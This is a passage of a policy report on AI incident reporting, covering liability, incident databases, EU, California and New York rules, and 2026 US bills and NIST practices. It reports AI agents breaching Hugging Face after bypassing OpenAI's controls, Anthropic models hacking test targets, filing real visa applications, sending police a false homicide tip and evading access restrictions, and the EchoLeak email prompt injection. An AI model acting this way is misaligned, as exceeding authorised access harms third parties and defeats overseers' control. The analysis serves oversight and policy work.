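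When definitions are unclear, each company can decide that an event doesn't count. Definitions differ on whether near misses are incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, a company could reasonably record one fault, a thousand incidents or, if it knows of no injuries, none.

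The evidence may also disappear before anyone investigates. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept user inputs and model outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. These limits protect privacy, but there may be no log to examine when a harm takes months to emerge.

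Liability is probably the main reason companies don't share what they record. McGregor argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a written account of how a product hurt someone, and that a company could be forced to hand it over in legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while some 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. A cautious company might therefore prefer to log "user complaints" and "bug reports" rather than incidents. McGregor calls such records "incident analogues" and says many companies already collect them.

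The argument is plausible, though McGregor offers no data on how many companies hold back for this reason. Lawsuits also bring incidents to light. Many of the self-harm records in the OECD monitor are about court cases, and legal proceedings account for several of the few incidents that companies disclosed to investors. Liability probably discourages voluntary reports of minor harms and near misses but exposes some of the most serious cases through lawsuits.

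Finally, the databases favour the kinds of harm that the press prefers to cover. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Reddy's case fits this description well. As a contrasting example, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to investigate, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The AIID's Kosovo search suggests that editors can find many incidents when they look beyond English-language sources.

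Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report. None of its records contains a child's own account, because each came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Failures inside organisations are also hard to see. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found few disclosures from the developers or the organisations using the systems, so its data largely omitted problems known only to insiders.

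### Proposed remedies

The aviation industry treats mistakes as opportunities to learn, which encourages staff to report them, and McGregor wants a similarly blameless culture for AI. This could make employees who fear for their jobs more willing to report incidents. It would do little about lawsuits, because a company's promise not to blame its engineers doesn't stop a bereaved family from suing. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using incident reports in court, but that might deprive the family of its best evidence.

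McGregor also recommends that companies have their lawyers and engineers work together to turn each incident into a new engineering requirement without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer. But the public would not necessarily learn of more incidents, and a process designed to limit liability could make the records less candid.

McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents, because they have coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades and companies generally accept that this serves their interests too. A good candidate is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories described what happened but didn't give enough detail to establish why the assistant complied. A government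 body might be able to obtain the logs. However, security reporting would miss Reddy's case and nearly all of the self-harm cases, because they involved no attack. McGregor presents it as a first step and wants governments to label the data clearly as security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all harms.

Better incident reports would still not be enough for harms that are private or widely spread. For these, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data. OpenAI's 0.15% figure, a single voluntary disclosure, made it possible to estimate the scale of a problem for which the databases had only a few dozen records, many of them duplicates. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish, and it warns that later figures may not be comparable. Even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

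Surveys don't depend on a company's cooperation. An October 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. That survey measured exposure, but researchers could also ask whether a chatbot had ever made things worse. They would still miss people who died, and some respondents would not recognise the harm or want to talk about it.

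## Do formal reporting channels exist now?

The EU and California now require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain severe incidents, and New York will do so from 2027. NIST's 2024 statement that no formal channels exist is therefore out of date for those incidents, but it is still close to the truth for most other harms from generative AI. If Gemini sent Vidhay Reddy the same threatening message today, Google would probably not have to report it under any of these laws.

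### What the EU, California and New York require

None of the three laws defines an AI incident in general. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, each defines a narrower category of event that triggers a report. In the EU AI Act this is a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to health;
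- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is close to the OECD definition that NIST adapted, but with a higher bar for most kinds of harm. California's SB 53 is about frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and its "critical safety incident" is much narrower:

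- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

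California's SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reports to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
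|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
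| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Only in anonymised yearly summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State office for frontier AI | Not individually |
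| SEC rules | Companies listed in the US | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company judges it material | SEC | Yes |

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months for most uses. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply. The separate duty under Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It matters more for chatbots because a general-purpose assistant is usually not a high-risk system under the Act, although the model behind it may well pose systemic risk.

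The definitions lead to different results for the self-harm cases discussed earlier. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the developer might have to report it in the EU, where the definition includes deaths that a system indirectly leads to. In California, the same death would be hard to fit into any of the four categories, because a harmful reply doesn't involve a stolen model or, in any ordinary sense, a loss of control. The EU definition excludes near misses, and in California only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

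Some older US laws also apply to AI companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the SEC's rule, the data breach laws of all 50 states, and federal breach rules for sectors such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that hides known dangers or misrepresents its safeguards. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

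The SEC's rule is the only one in the table that makes individual reports public. If every developer complied fully with the other rules, regulators might learn much more, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would gain little, as would researchers who rely on public records.

### The Hugging Face breach

A serious incident tested the new laws within months. In July 2026, OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic, OpenAI also quarantined the model involved and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

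California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their answer fits the wording of SB 53, whose clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or injury. The damage to Hugging Face was presumably far below $1 billion. The clause on deception would have required evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, outside a test of that behaviour, and that they materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore escape its developer's controls and break into another company without the developer having to report it to the state.

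OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI criticizes the EU because it does not then require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's own investigation produced concrete lessons, but GovAI considers it too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

GovAI also points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had breached, and it takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting laws. However, reports under these laws are mostly confidential, so the public would not have learned of the incidents from them anyway. California's answer is stronger evidence of gaps, because it shows that a breach this serious can fall outside a law written for frontier AI.

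Because companies have no duty to report incidents, legislators have had to ask about them. Merken and Scarcella report that some of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Legislators asked Anthropic about anomalous activity in a letter of 10 August, but its reply did not address the question. In a later letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an AI security firm, had noticed such activity in the test environments before 23 July. The office also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. A regulator with the power to demand records would be in a stronger position, if the records still existed.

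### Bills and demands in Washington

On 18 June 2026, Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would have NIST develop a programme for the voluntary reporting of AI flaws. Two days later, Ross offered a fuller text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), under which NIST would create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST would also bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "incident", "hazard" and "accident".

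The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Gemini's capacity to produce an abusive message is a flaw, whereas an incident occurred when such a message frightened Reddy and his sister. The bill's provisions on incidents are more tentative. NIST would convene stakeholders to consider a voluntary tracking process, assess whether it would be useful and cost-effective, and report to Congress within three years of enactment. Even if Congress had passed the bill at once, a recommendation on incident reporting might not have arrived until 2029. A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, followed on 25 June.

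The White House moved faster after Anthropic disclosed an incident in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

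Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its models had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands and bypassed restrictions on access to certain public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than some it had disclosed before. It restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

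The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called the process "not optional". However, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no clear penalty or means of enforcement in the statement. The task force did refer to a memorandum of understanding with the leading US developers. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The demand was broader than any of the laws in the table, but there was no procedure for meeting it when it was issued.

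It also left open how much the public should be told. The task force told Anthropic it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic did not name the government bodies in its public report, and said some of the affected parties had asked it not to. A victim's wish for privacy can conflict with public disclosure, and a formal rule would have to specify which takes priority.

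The main problem in these cases was slow detection, which faster notification would not have solved. The model sent the homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew of the tip, so a 15-day deadline starting on discovery would have made little difference. The visa application from May went unnoticed for even longer.

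### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, a week after the task force's statement, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The practices are more specific than the 2024 profile about what to report. They use the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, for cases in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed.

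The biggest change from the profile is that a control incident doesn't have to cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they did no obvious damage. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Hoefer writes that companies can share information about both with the three agencies, whereas the profile gave them nowhere to report near misses.

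The practices are also stricter about evidence and preparation. Under them, developers should set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance, rehearse their response, and open a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. According to Hoefer, the practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and a root cause analysis. The severity scores, which the profile lacked, are still unfinished, and the agencies list them as future work.

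In other respects the practices cover less than the profile. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. They may not cover a chatbot that tells a student to die, because it has not clearly broken out of its operator's controls. They also exclude incidents caused primarily by outside attacks, because the agencies treat an action directed by an attacker as "instructed". EchoLeak, the flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract data from Microsoft's assistant, would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity matter. The task force has a wider interest, which according to Hoefer includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards.

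The agencies have not described control incidents consistently. NSA (2026) says in its press release that they involve actions "with real-world impacts", but the practices also cover incidents that never affect an external party. A company that read only the press release might not report an escape that it contained within its own network. Those escapes may be the most useful to study because they show which safeguards worked.

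### Reports from outsiders

The laws and practices so far rely on developers to report on themselves. Users and independent researchers also find problems, but often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 prominent reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some of the experts tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

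The 12 existing systems differed widely. Only three let people report anonymously: those run by Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

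Even someone who finds the right company may choose the wrong form. Google's programme for reporting vulnerabilities accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Sumedha Reddy would have had to work out that her brother's conversation was a content problem and not a vulnerability, which was harder than posting it on Reddit.

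Reporting some incidents is also legally risky. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime whatever a person's motive, so a researcher who saves a model's output as evidence may break the law. Only the AI Incident Database gave people who report incidents guidance on this risk.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, works as follows:

1. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the problem, for example whether it has already caused harm.
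2. The form then shows only the further questions that are relevant. Six fields are required, out of between 17 and 30.
3. The software produces a standardised report that other organisations' software can read.
4. The reporter downloads the report, or sends it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

This partly resolves the conflict between short and long forms. A developer needs to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, because the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products. Being able to send one report to several recipients is probably even more valuable, since some flaws affect models from many developers and recipients rarely pass reports on.

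By the audit's criteria, FLARE-AI collects more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems, but Longpre and colleagues chose those criteria and designed their form with them in mind. Their system also can't make a company respond. Their work has had some influence on the wording of legislation, since H.R. 9333 defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as the paper.

### How much should be mandatory?

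GovAI wants governments to widen the mandatory rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to the company responsible for it. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so.

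The main argument for including near misses is that they provide more cases to learn from. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that luck prevents serious harm in 99 of every 100 dangerous failures. A regulator that receives reports only of serious incidents then has one case to study instead of 100, and the first it sees may be a disaster. This argument has some force for AI because developers often give the same model, with the same weaknesses, to millions of users.

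The first argument for a narrower duty is the workload. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors already generate many alerts that people must check. An agent in training may try forbidden actions thousands of times, and a rule that treated each blocked attempt as a near miss would make the important reports hard to find. The federal definition doesn't fully prevent this, since engineers can disagree about which risks were "reasonably foreseeable", and a company might report everything to avoid penalties or almost nothing to avoid publicity.

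The other objection is that candid reports can become evidence against the company in litigation. Voluntary schemes such as the one in H.R. 9333 don't force companies to create such evidence, and their supporters can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents that no US law clearly required them to report. But those two companies were under intense scrutiny, and their disclosures provide no information about developers that kept quiet. Voluntary reporting also let the companies decide how far to investigate.

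As a compromise, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Protecting reports of near misses seems to do little harm at first, because nobody has been hurt and so nobody loses a claim. But if a company reports a near miss in March and the same fault injures someone in June, the March report is the best proof that the company knew of the danger. A safe harbour would either keep that report out of court or give companies less reason to report.

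A reasonable middle position would require a report whenever an AI system acts without authorisation on someone else's systems, even if no one is hurt. Such events are fairly easy to define and would include the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. Reporting of near misses that stay inside a company could remain voluntary until regulators know how many there are. Neither this rule nor GovAI's proposals would do much to help people in Reddy's position, who need a duty that covers what a chatbot says to its users.
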